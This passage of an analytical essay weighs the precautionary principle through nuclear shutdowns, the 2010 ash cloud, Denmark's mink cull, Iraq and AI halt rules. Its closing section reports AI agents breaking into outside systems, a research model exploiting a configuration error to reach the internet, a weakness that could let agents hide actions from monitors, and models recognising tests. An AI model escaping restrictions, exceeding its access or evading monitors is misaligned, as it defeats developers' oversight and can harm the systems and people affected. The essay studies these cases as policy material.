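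False alarms are hard to count for a different reason. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review with the same title as the 2001 volume, Maynard found it odd that the editors had looked for precautions that later proved unnecessary, asking, "How could you tell?" Drug companies may abandon many harmless medicines after a worrying laboratory result, and nobody learns that they were harmless because nobody takes them. Once a substance is off the market, researchers have no users to study, and few companies will pay to prove it was safe.

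A successful precaution can look exactly like a false alarm, because in both cases the government acts and nothing terrible happens. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more safety data, and its manufacturer complained about the delay. People know she was right because other countries had approved the drug, and thousands of children there were born with severe deformities. If every country had waited, her caution might now be considered needless regulation.

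The best way to tell a false alarm from a danger that a precaution averted is to look at people who did not take the precaution. This comparison shows that the swine flu programme was a false alarm, though few precautions can be tested so clearly. The virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine cannot explain its absence.

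### Four halts

Costs are easier to measure when a government stops something that people use every day. The four halts below are among the best documented.

| Halt | What set it off | How long it lasted | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's nuclear reactors | The Fukushima accident, March 2011 | Complete by May 2012; lasting restarts from August 2015 | Yes, but slowly |
| Germany's nuclear reactors | The same accident | Eight closed in 2011, the last three in April 2023 | Yes at first, but hardly once dismantling began |
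| European airspace | Ash from an Icelandic volcano, April 2010 | About six days | Yes, within hours |
| Denmark's mink farms | Mutated coronavirus in mink, November 2020 | Most animals dead within weeks; farming banned until the end of 2022 | Not for the animals, and hardly for the industry |

### Japan's reactors

Japan's reactors closed one by one, without a single order, because they have to stop regularly for inspection and the authorities let hardly any restart after the Fukushima accident. Two ran from July 2012 to September 2013. Power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil instead, which raised fossil fuels' share of electricity from 62 to 88 percent in four years. Japan's economy ministry put the extra cost at about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65 percent of the country's economic output.

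*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines whether higher electricity prices caused deaths. Prices rose by up to 38 percent in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, but by much less in regions that had used little. The government had to approve each increase, so the changes mostly reflected the cost of supply, not local demand. This let the economists compare places and months that were alike except for the price of power.

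Neidell and colleagues used monthly data on 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014. Households used less electricity after prices rose, especially in winter, when most Japanese homes outside the north rely on it for heating. Very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive. They estimate at least 1,280 additional deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so if everyone else was affected equally, the national total would be more than 4,500.

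The national figure is less certain than the urban one. People in the countryside are older on average, which might make cold homes more dangerous, but in the north more of them heat with kerosene instead of electricity. A later paper, *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023), studied the government's campaigns to save power after the accident and found extra deaths mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. Both studies suggest that using less electricity killed people, but they disagree about which season mattered most. Neither measures deaths from the smoke from burning more fossil fuels.

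Neidell and colleagues compare their estimate with the toll of the accident itself. One projection puts eventual deaths from radiation at 130, and their research brief, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, adds 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation. The comparison doesn't settle whether the halt was a mistake, because closing the other reactors could prevent future accidents but not undo this one. To prevent as many deaths as it caused by 2014, the halt would have had to avert more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in about four years, when Japan had had one in the previous 45.

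A defender could reply that the next accident might have been much worse. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission outlined a worst case for the prime minister in which people might have had to leave Tokyo. The accident also showed that regulators had underestimated tsunamis, so there was a strong case for stopping vulnerable reactors until engineers had checked them. That reasoning supports stopping each reactor only until it passes its check. Stricter safety standards took effect in July 2013, but the reviews were slow, and only fourteen reactors had restarted by the end of 2024.

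### Germany's phase-out

Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors permanently. It had already planned to phase out nuclear power under a 2002 law, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives a few months before Fukushima. The accident led her to reverse that extension, so many of the closures had been planned years earlier.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

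A higher estimate, from a 2019 working version, is still in circulation. It put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that version's figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year. The estimate fell from $12 billion to €3–8 billion between drafts, which is a reason to treat the exact number with care, but even €3 billion a year is a large cost.

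The threshold formula gives the accident rate that would have justified the cost of closing the German reactors. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, about €180 billion. If the closures cost €3 billion a year, they would pay for themselves by preventing one such accident every 60 years, or every 22 years if they cost €8 billion. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for a total of about 15,000 years and had two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 would have had one about every 750 years. Even if an accident in crowded Germany cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the closures would still cost more than they saved.

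This calculation leaves out nuclear waste and assumes that future accidents will be about as frequent as past ones. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to "significantly overestimate" the risk or cost of an accident to consider the phase-out worthwhile. Their result depends on what replaced the reactors. Far fewer people would have breathed coal smoke if Germany had closed its coal plants before its reactors.

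Hansen and Tickner could not have counted these deaths with their method. They listed nuclear power as a case where critics had viewed the risk too narrowly by ignoring waste and expense. Because the danger of a reactor accident is real, closing reactors is not a false alarm by their definition, however many people the replacement power kills.

### The ash cloud of April 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines over Java, and in 1989 the same happened to a KLM jumbo over Alaska. Both crews restarted the engines and landed. Afterwards, the international guidance was to avoid ash at any concentration, which cost little as long as planes could fly around a plume.

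On 14 April 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began throwing ash high into the air, and the wind carried it over some of the world's busiest airspace. A zero-ash rule made no distinction between forecasts of thin and thick ash, so authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace from 15 April. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights, stranding or delaying some 10 million passengers. The airlines' trade association estimated their lost revenue at $1.7 billion, or about $280 million a day.

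Regulators dropped the rule within the week. Engine makers had never stated how much ash was safe, because under the guidance they had no reason to. Regulators now pressed them to do so, and several airlines flew test flights and inspected the engines. On 19 April, European transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace according to how much ash it contained. The next day Britain's Civil Aviation Authority let planes fly in up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, with extra inspections wherever there was more than 0.2. In May it allowed flights of limited duration in up to 4 milligrams if the engine makers agreed. The volcano was still erupting, and shorter closures followed, but flights continued over most of Europe.

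Closing the airspace may have prevented a disaster. Finnish fighter jets that flew on the first morning came back with melted ash in an engine, and scientists who later analysed the particles found them sharp enough to damage aircraft. But the new ash limits were partly guesswork, made under heavy commercial pressure. The absence of crashes afterwards is reassuring but doesn't prove the limits were safe, because forecasters were also unsure how much ash the planes had met. The main improvement was that the rule now depended on a quantity people could estimate, argue about and revise.

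### Denmark's mink

Denmark was the world's largest producer of mink fur when the coronavirus reached its farms in June 2020. On 4 November the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that all the country's mink, about 15 million animals, had to be killed. Health officials had found a mutated form of the virus, called Cluster 5, in twelve people. Early laboratory tests suggested that antibodies might work less well against it, and officials feared that it could make the vaccines then in development less effective.

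The government had no legal power to give that order. The law let it kill mink on infected farms and in zones around them, but not healthy mink in the rest of the country. Police nevertheless telephoned farmers and told them to kill their animals. Within days ministers admitted the mistake, but they could not win the three-quarters majority needed to rush a new law through parliament. The agriculture minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned on 18 November. Parliament passed the law on 21 December, when most of the mink were already dead.

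In June 2022, a commission of inquiry found that Frederiksen's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, but that she had not known the order lacked a legal basis. It criticised several senior officials more severely. Parliament reprimanded her, and an allied party used the affair to force an early election.

Cluster 5 had probably died out by the time of the order. On 19 November the health ministry said that nobody had found a case since mid-September and that the variant was very likely extinct. Even so, the cull was not simply a false alarm. Danish researchers later reported in the journal *Eurosurveillance* that the virus had reached 290 of 1,147 mink farms and that about 27 percent of the virus strains from people in North Jutland were linked to mink. Milder measures had failed to stop the spread, and another dangerous variant could have emerged. Nobody can say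 whether one would have, because the cull killed the animals in which it might have evolved.

In January 2021 parliament agreed to compensate farmers and related businesses, at an expected cost of up to about 19 billion kroner, or $3.1 billion. At the $6.5 million a life used earlier for the Iraq war, that is the value of about 480 lives. If a vaccine-resistant variant would have killed 10,000 people, and the cull was certain to prevent it, the threshold probability was a little under 5 percent. A variant that spread around the world could have killed far more, which would make the threshold much lower. But the cull should be compared with the next best measure, such as killing mink only in the affected regions and banning breeding for a season. That would have preserved healthy breeding stock while scientists found out whether Cluster 5 was still circulating.

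In the rush, workers buried millions of mink in shallow graves, where gases pushed some of the bodies back to the surface. In 2021 the authorities had to dig up the mink and burn them. The ban on mink farming expired at the end of 2022, but almost all the farmers had chosen compensation for closing permanently.

### Length, revision and reversal

The airspace closure was expensive each day, but its total cost was low because regulators took less than a week to replace the rule that had caused it. Japan's halt did less harm in its first year than in later ones, because electricity prices rose gradually as power companies used up their other savings and applied for increases. A shorter halt would probably have avoided most of the deaths, and engineers could have inspected the most exposed reactors first. The German government fixed its closing dates in 2011 and kept almost entirely to them.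 It postponed the last closures by three and a half months, and only because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

How long a measure lasts matters less when it does its damage at once. Denmark learned within about two weeks that Cluster 5 had probably disappeared, which was quick for regulation but too late to save the mink. Officials therefore need better evidence before they start an irreversible response, because they cannot use later evidence to limit the damage. Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into every precautionary decision, and the swine flu programme shows that re-evaluation can work even after a bad start. Officials suspended the programme within weeks of learning about the nerve disease, when four-fifths of Americans had still not had the vaccine.

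Four halts are too few to establish a general rule, and these four attracted attention partly because they did so much harm. Researchers have less reason to study a halt that ended quietly after a good inspection. Still, harm also grew with time in the asbestos case, where the government failed to act. If the Dutch estimate is right, waiting from 1965 to 1993 to ban asbestos led to about 1,200 additional victims for each year of delay.

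## Narrower versions that try to keep what is right

In 2006, Sunstein proposed two narrower principles, one centered on whether a decision can be undone, which mattered so much for Denmark's mink, and the other covering catastrophes. The same year, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to state exactly when maximin is reasonable. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four colleagues later restricted strict precaution to threats of total ruin. In 2000, the European Commission had instead put most of its conditions on the response.

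### Paying to keep a choice open

Sunstein's irreversible harm principle applies when a harm cannot be undone and regulators lack information about how large or likely it is. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that they should then pay for an "option", meaning the ability to prevent the harm later. The idea comes from finance, where investors pay for the right to buy a share at a fixed price and use that right only if the share turns out to be worth more.

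Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million but would flood a forest. There is a 30 percent chance that a rare species lives there, which would make the forest worth $250 million. Otherwise it is worth $20 million. The forest's expected value is 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 20, or $89 million, so building the dam at once looks better by $11 million.

But a one-year survey would show whether the species is there. The government could then keep the forest if it is and build the dam if it isn't. This plan has an expected value of 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 100, or $145 million, so the government should be willing to pay up to $45 million, in survey costs and lost electricity, to put off the decision.

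This calculation uses ordinary expected value, with waiting added as a choice, so even people who reject the precautionary principle can accept it. By the same calculation, the option to wait would be worth nothing if the survey could not detect the species. With asbestos, researchers needed decades to learn whether a given level of exposure was safe, so an option to wait a year or two would have been worth little.

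The main difficulty, which Sunstein accepts, is that precautions can be irreversible too. A government that spends a billion dollars on equipment to cut emissions cannot recover the money if the danger turns out to be small, and a country that dismantles its reactors cannot restart them. Regulators therefore have to compare the later options each choice would rule out, and the principle supports caution only if the risky activity would rule out more than the precaution would.

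### Extra weight for catastrophe

Sunstein's other principle covers catastrophes, reversible or not. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against the worst case. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and brings benefits only in the distant future. And officials sometimes know what might happen without knowing how likely it is. Sunstein's main example is climate change, but he also applies the principle to terrorism and avian flu.

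Where officials can estimate probabilities, they still multiply harms by them and compare the result with the cost of acting. But they count effects that a death toll leaves out. If an attack killed 500,000 people in one city, it would also wreck the city's hospitals and businesses, and people might flee other cities. In the threshold formula, this works like Stern and Wiener's catastrophe premium, multiplying the loss L by some factor m greater than 1:

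p* = (C + K) / (e × m × L)

A factor of ten reduces the threshold probability to a tenth of what it was. If the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe, the part of K that represents this danger must be multiplied by the same factor.

This approach has no agreed way to choose m, so an official who has already decided on a policy can choose a value large enough to justify it. Extra weight can also count the same caution twice, as happened with the intelligence on Iraq. If analysts have already calculated the expected loss correctly, the public's tendency to underestimate it is no reason to increase it.

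### When the worst case may decide

Gardiner's 2006 article, "A Core Precautionary Principle", deals with choices in which officials cannot estimate the probabilities. He took three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
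3. The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The threats they consider are realistic.

Suppose a village's traditional grain always feeds everyone. A trader offers a new variety that might yield a surplus to sell, but it has failed in other valleys, and nobody knows how often it would fail in this one. If the villagers have little use for a surplus and a failed harvest would mean famine, all four conditions hold and they should keep the old grain.

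Changing any of these facts can change the answer. If long trials show that the new grain fails once in a million harvests, the villagers can calculate expected values. If children are dying for lack of medicine that a surplus would buy, the possible gain matters a great deal. If the old grain also fails in some years, keeping it doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum. And if the only objection to the new grain is that it might anger a spirit, the threat is not realistic.

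The conditions answer several earlier criticisms. Requiring realism excludes Manson's imaginary catastrophes, such as a coal ban that leads to nuclear war. The second condition rules out giving up large benefits to avoid a small loss.

The first and fourth conditions can both hold, although they seem to conflict because calling a threat realistic is already a judgement about its probability. An expert might be confident that a risk lies between one in 10,000 and one in ten without being able to narrow it further. That range is enough to take the threat seriously but too wide for a useful calculation.

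A stronger objection is that the second condition rarely holds in the disputes where people want a rule. Patients care about new drugs, and households about the price of electricity. Gardiner thought his principle fitted important environmental cases, including climate change, but people in poor countries may lose a great deal if energy becomes more expensive.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects more broadly that no single decision rule can capture precaution. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and keep well away from the rocks without choosing between options by their worst outcomes. This is a fair criticism of any claim that Gardiner's rule covers all of precaution, but the rule could still be right for cases that meet its conditions.

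*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) challenges the first condition, arguing that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than unknown probabilities. Risk-avoidance is the idea that worse scenarios deserve more attention, even when people know exactly how likely they are.

The earlier example of maximin, in which one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5, shows how this could work. Expected value favours the second option if the better state has a probability above one in nine. Maximin never favours it. One simple form of risk-avoidance squares the probability of the better state before using it, which raises the threshold from one in nine to one in three. A person who reasons this way gives extra weight to the worst case but will still risk it for a good enough chance of a large gain.

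In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst case is bad and fairly likely, and another is that it is improbable but so bad that its expected cost is still high. Cost-benefit analysis could recommend the same precaution in both situations, so maximin adds little there.

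The case for maximin is stronger under the other two conditions. One is that the probabilities have "fat tails", so extreme outcomes are more likely than usual. The other is uncertainty about the probabilities, which Sunstein calls Knightian after the economist Frank Knight. Even then, Sunstein hesitates if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. A new technology may have a small or unknown chance of producing a "miracle", which maximin would ignore. This reservation is close to Gardiner's second condition.

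Sunstein was more favourable to maximin in his 2021 book, *Averting Catastrophe*, where he argues that it may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough. He has not settled what to do when both the danger and the cost of avoiding it are enormous. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) ends with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

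### Strict precaution only against ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) keeps the strictness of the strong principle but applies it only to systemic harms, which can spread through a whole system, and only if they could end in total and irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. It would require the proponents of an action that could cause such harm to show with near-certainty that the action is safe before it goes ahead. For local or recoverable harms, the paper recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

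The distinction depends partly on fat tails, where a single extreme case can dominate the total. One person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined, whereas one very heavy person hardly affects the total weight of a crowd. The group thinks global trade and travel have given more dangers fat tails, because a failure in one place can now spread everywhere.

Their best-known argument concerns repeated exposure. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance of ruin after n occasions is

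1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1 percent annual risk of ruin grows to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, over 100 years and to more than 99 percent over 500. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a one in 10,000 risk, which also reaches 63 percent after 10,000 exposures. Someone who accepts such a risk once has the same reason to accept it again, and people who have been ruined get no further chances. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must "consider *any* genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

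This is even stricter than the literal one percent doctrine, because it has no minimum probability. But the argument shows only that ruin is almost certain if the risk never ends and never falls below some fixed level. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year, the total chance of ruin is only about 2 percent, however long the activity continues. Because repeated risks add up, a society could also limit the total risk it will ever accept and count each exposure against that limit, without treating every small risk as intolerable.

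They also argue that ruin lasts forever and is therefore an infinite loss, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging. If every available policy has some chance of ending in extinction, every policy has an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot show which is best. Humanity will probably not last forever, so its extinction would be an enormous loss but perhaps not an infinite one.

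Their argument about scepticism is more persuasive. Doubts about climate models, which people often cite as a reason to do less, make extreme outcomes more likely in both directions, and the chance of less warming than expected cannot compensate for the risk of extinction. Suppose scientists expect 3 degrees of warming, 8 degrees would bring ruin, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance of reaching 8 degrees is about one in 3.5 million if the standard deviation is 1 degree, and about one in 160 if it is 2 degrees.

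The most serious objection to the ruin principle is that precaution can also risk ruin. Suppose natural pandemics and other dangers have a 0.3 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and a new technology would reduce the total annual risk to 0.1 percent, including the risk from the technology itself. Over a century, the chance of ruin is about 26 percent without the technology and less than 10 percent with it. A rule against anything that might cause ruin would forbid the safer choice. Steel's consistency requirement would rule out this use of the rule, because banning the technology avoids one risk of ruin by accepting a larger one.

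Taleb and colleagues see part of the problem. They warn that people often mistake local harm for ruin, and that overreacting can then be like dangerous surgery to remove a harmless growth. They add that intervening against a real threat of ruin may also create new systemic risks. They therefore prefer to stop whatever is causing the danger, or to put up barriers to keep failures from spreading. This advice works well when people are causing the danger, but it doesn't help against an asteroid or a natural pandemic, which no one can prevent by stopping an activity.

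Their examples show how much depends on classifying a danger correctly. They accept small amounts of nuclear power, because scientists have studied its risks and an accident would be local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and breed with wild relatives, and because people eat maize products almost everywhere. They answer the argument that such crops might prevent famine by saying that hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policy. Critics can accept their rule about ruin and still deny that a modified maize plant could cause ruin. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2016 that there was no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods, but Taleb's group would not accept a lack of observed harm as proof of safety.

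Looking at how far a harm could spread, unlike asking for a plausible mechanism, can flag a danger before anyone knows how it would come about. Even without knowing how chlorofluorocarbons might damage the ozone layer, regulators could have noticed that these long-lasting gases would spread through the whole atmosphere. But the same test would also have raised suspicions about harmless gases that spread as widely.

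A rule that refuses every trade-off between ruin and ordinary benefits also faces a formal difficulty, similar to the one Peterson found. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which illustrate how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods.

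A compromise rule might let a government raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 0.01 percentage points at a time in return for ordinary benefits, but forbid larger increases. After 1,000 permitted steps, the chance could have risen by 10 percentage points. If the rule instead forbids every increase, no benefit can justify even a one-in-a-trillion risk. Stefánsson says that how people interpret his results will depend on their views and commitments. A critic can use them against the principle, while a supporter can reject one of the formal requirements or stop applying the principle to such choices.

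### The Commission's conditions

The European Commission wrote its communication of February 2000 for officials who regulate food, chemicals and other products. They may consider precautions once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has left the risk too uncertain. The communication then sets conditions on what they do:

| Condition | What officials must do |
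|---|---|
| Proportionality | Fit the measure to the level of protection they have chosen |
| Non-discrimination | Treat comparable situations alike |
| Consistency | Act in line with similar measures they have already taken |
| Examination of costs and benefits | Consider the effects of acting and of not acting, including economic effects where feasible |
| Review | Revisit the measure as new scientific data appear |
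| Responsibility for evidence | Be able to say who must produce the missing science |

The argument for these conditions is that they prevent several of the mistakes in earlier cases. The consistency test, for example, would have made it hard for European officials to justify treating carbadox in pigs differently from hormones in beef. Making someone responsible in advance for finding out how much volcanic ash was safe might have shortened the airspace closure. Review also lets officials lift some precautions after learning more.

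The weak point is the phrase "chosen level of protection", because a government that chooses a very high level can call almost any ban proportionate. The Commission warned that regulators can rarely reduce a risk to zero, but it left the choice of level to politicians. Its conditions list what officials should examine but don't specify how much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe. Supporters of strong precaution worry instead that a company could use the demand for studies to delay action, as the cigarette companies did.

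### The invasion of Iraq under each repair

The table shows what each repair would have implied about invading Iraq in early March 2003, while inspectors were still at work.

| Repair | Result | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm principle | Refuses the war for the time being | More information was coming, and nobody could undo an invasion |
| Catastrophic harm principle | Depends on the estimates | The expected benefit had to exceed the cost |
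| Gardiner's core principle | Gives the war no support | Invading did not guarantee an acceptable minimum |
| Ruin principle | Gives the war no support | The danger was not systemic ruin |
| Commission's conditions | Refuse the war | Proportionality, because a milder measure was still in use |

The irreversible harm principle gives the clearest reason to wait. Supporters of the war could reply that waiting was also irreversible, because nobody could safely invade Iraq once it had a nuclear weapon. But American intelligence expected Iraq to have one within the decade, not within months, so a short delay would have ruled out few options. Iraq could have transferred germs or nerve gas at any time, including during the invasion.

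The catastrophic harm principle, with a factor of ten, lowers the earlier thresholds for the war from 3 percent to 0.3 percent at Nordhaus's low cost, and from 59 percent to 5.9 percent at his high cost. These figures leave out the people the war would kill. Someone who saw a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack could have supported the invasion if they expected a short war, but not a long one. But officials also had to compare the war with inspections. If inspections would have cut the chance of attack from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the war could have removed only the remaining 0.2 percent, which is below even the low-cost threshold of 0.3 percent.

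The invasion of Iraq meets only some of Gardiner's conditions. Officials had no reliable probability that Saddam would give weapons to terrorists, and leaving him in power might have led to an unacceptable attack. But the CIA had warned that an invasion might provoke him to attack, so the war risked the same outcome. Because invading did not guarantee an acceptable minimum outcome, the principle does not apply, which leaves officials free to justify the war in some other way.

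A nuclear explosion in an American city would have killed a huge number of people but not ended civilisation, so Taleb's group would have left the decision to ordinary risk management. Biological weapons are a harder case, because smallpox can spread around the world and the October 2002 intelligence estimate put the chance that it was part of Iraq's weapons programme at about even. Even if that counted as a threat of ruin, an invasion is the kind of intervention the group warns against, because it might have released the virus.

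The Commission did not write its conditions with war in mind, but they clearly favour inspections over an invasion, because inspections were milder and easier to revise. The consistency test is less decisive, because a supporter of the invasion could use Runciman's argument that a war with North Korea or Pakistan would have been much more dangerous.

### Disputes about the conditions

The officials who wanted the war would not have conceded that it failed these tests. They could have said that inspections had already failed, that a nuclear explosion in a city was as bad as ruin, or that a quick war would guarantee safety. Bush called waiting the riskiest option, in effect denying that the milder measure was good enough. The conditions would have given his critics better questions to ask, but people would still have had to judge whether the answers were true.

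Each repair narrows the conditions under which the principle applies. Fewer people then object to the principle, but more of the argument concerns whether a particular danger meets those conditions. Almost everyone can agree to avoid extinction, or to accept a delay that does little harm and will bring useful information, but they can still disagree about whether modified maize threatens extinction or how much harm a delay would do.

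Some of these disagreements are easier to settle than others. Inspectors can say when they expect to finish, and other people can check whether they do. Whoever applies the rule has to use much more judgement to decide whether a threat is "realistic" or a lost benefit matters "little". Checking conditions also takes time, so a rule with many of them may prevent a needless war but let a real danger grow while officials study it.

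## Rules for halting AI, read as precautionary rules

AI companies have written rules for holding back their own most capable systems, and campaigners, researchers and strategists have proposed much stricter ones. Many of these rules contain a halt trigger, a condition set in advance under which AI training, deployment or operation must stop. The rules address the danger that people will use AI to make weapons or attack computer networks, and the danger that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people who built them. In the worst case, the second danger could lead to human extinction. Nobody could wait to observe extinction before regulating, so the people writing each rule have to decide what lesser evidence is enough.

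### Anthropic's safeguards and its pause pledge

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, and called the step precautionary.

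The trigger was very low, and Anthropic bore the burden of proof, since it could keep the lighter safeguards only by showing that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold. But the response was mild. Anthropic made the model harder to steal and added filters against a narrow class of questions about weapons, and customers could still use it for almost everything else. If the model was not dangerous, the company had wasted some money on security and some biologists had received unhelpful answers.

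Anthropic had also pledged to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that stops alone removes little of the danger if its rivals carry on. But if every company makes its restraint depend on the others, none of them has to stop. OpenAI included a similar exception in a 2025 update to its rules, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

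### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems, given only a general goal.

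In early August 2026, after a few days of testing a forthcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and used automated monitors to watch the model during training and evaluation.

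OpenAI already had reason to worry because in July, while it was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that act through software tools), the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the model behaved.

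The new monitoring system reverses the burden of proof on a small scale. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers, and said its tighter security had caused great cost and delay.

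The alarm about Astra's abilities was correct. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gone from ordinary user access to full control of a hardened operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this proof, it would have developed the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

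By then the company had restarted the large training run on 28 August and judged Astra's safeguards good enough to release it with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. In tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did.

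These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests and judged the results. An internal group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. In September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop systems it could not sufficiently safeguard if going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", but OpenAI itself decides which risks are unacceptable.

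### The September pause and safety cases

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

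This halt had a stronger trigger than the one in August, because a model had escaped its restrictions, and the response was broader. It could end quickly because the company had a definite question to answer, whether agents could still get out. The answer is less certain than the restart suggests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

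On 28 September OpenAI called for a more general rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

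The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further training. A model that knows it is being tested might behave well only during the test. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's release or its use inside the company.

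Safety cases reverse the burden of proof, because training stops by default and the people who want to continue must produce the evidence. But OpenAI has not set the standard the evidence must meet, and it calls a fully rigorous safety case an aspiration. The reviewers also work for the company that wants to train the model. This arrangement is weaker than drug approval, in which the manufacturer must convince an outside agency.

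By 18 November the company had extended the approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its training environments for frontier models will not connect to the live internet, and it has built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A fast stop makes halting less disruptive, since a false alarm does little harm if staff can also restart quickly.

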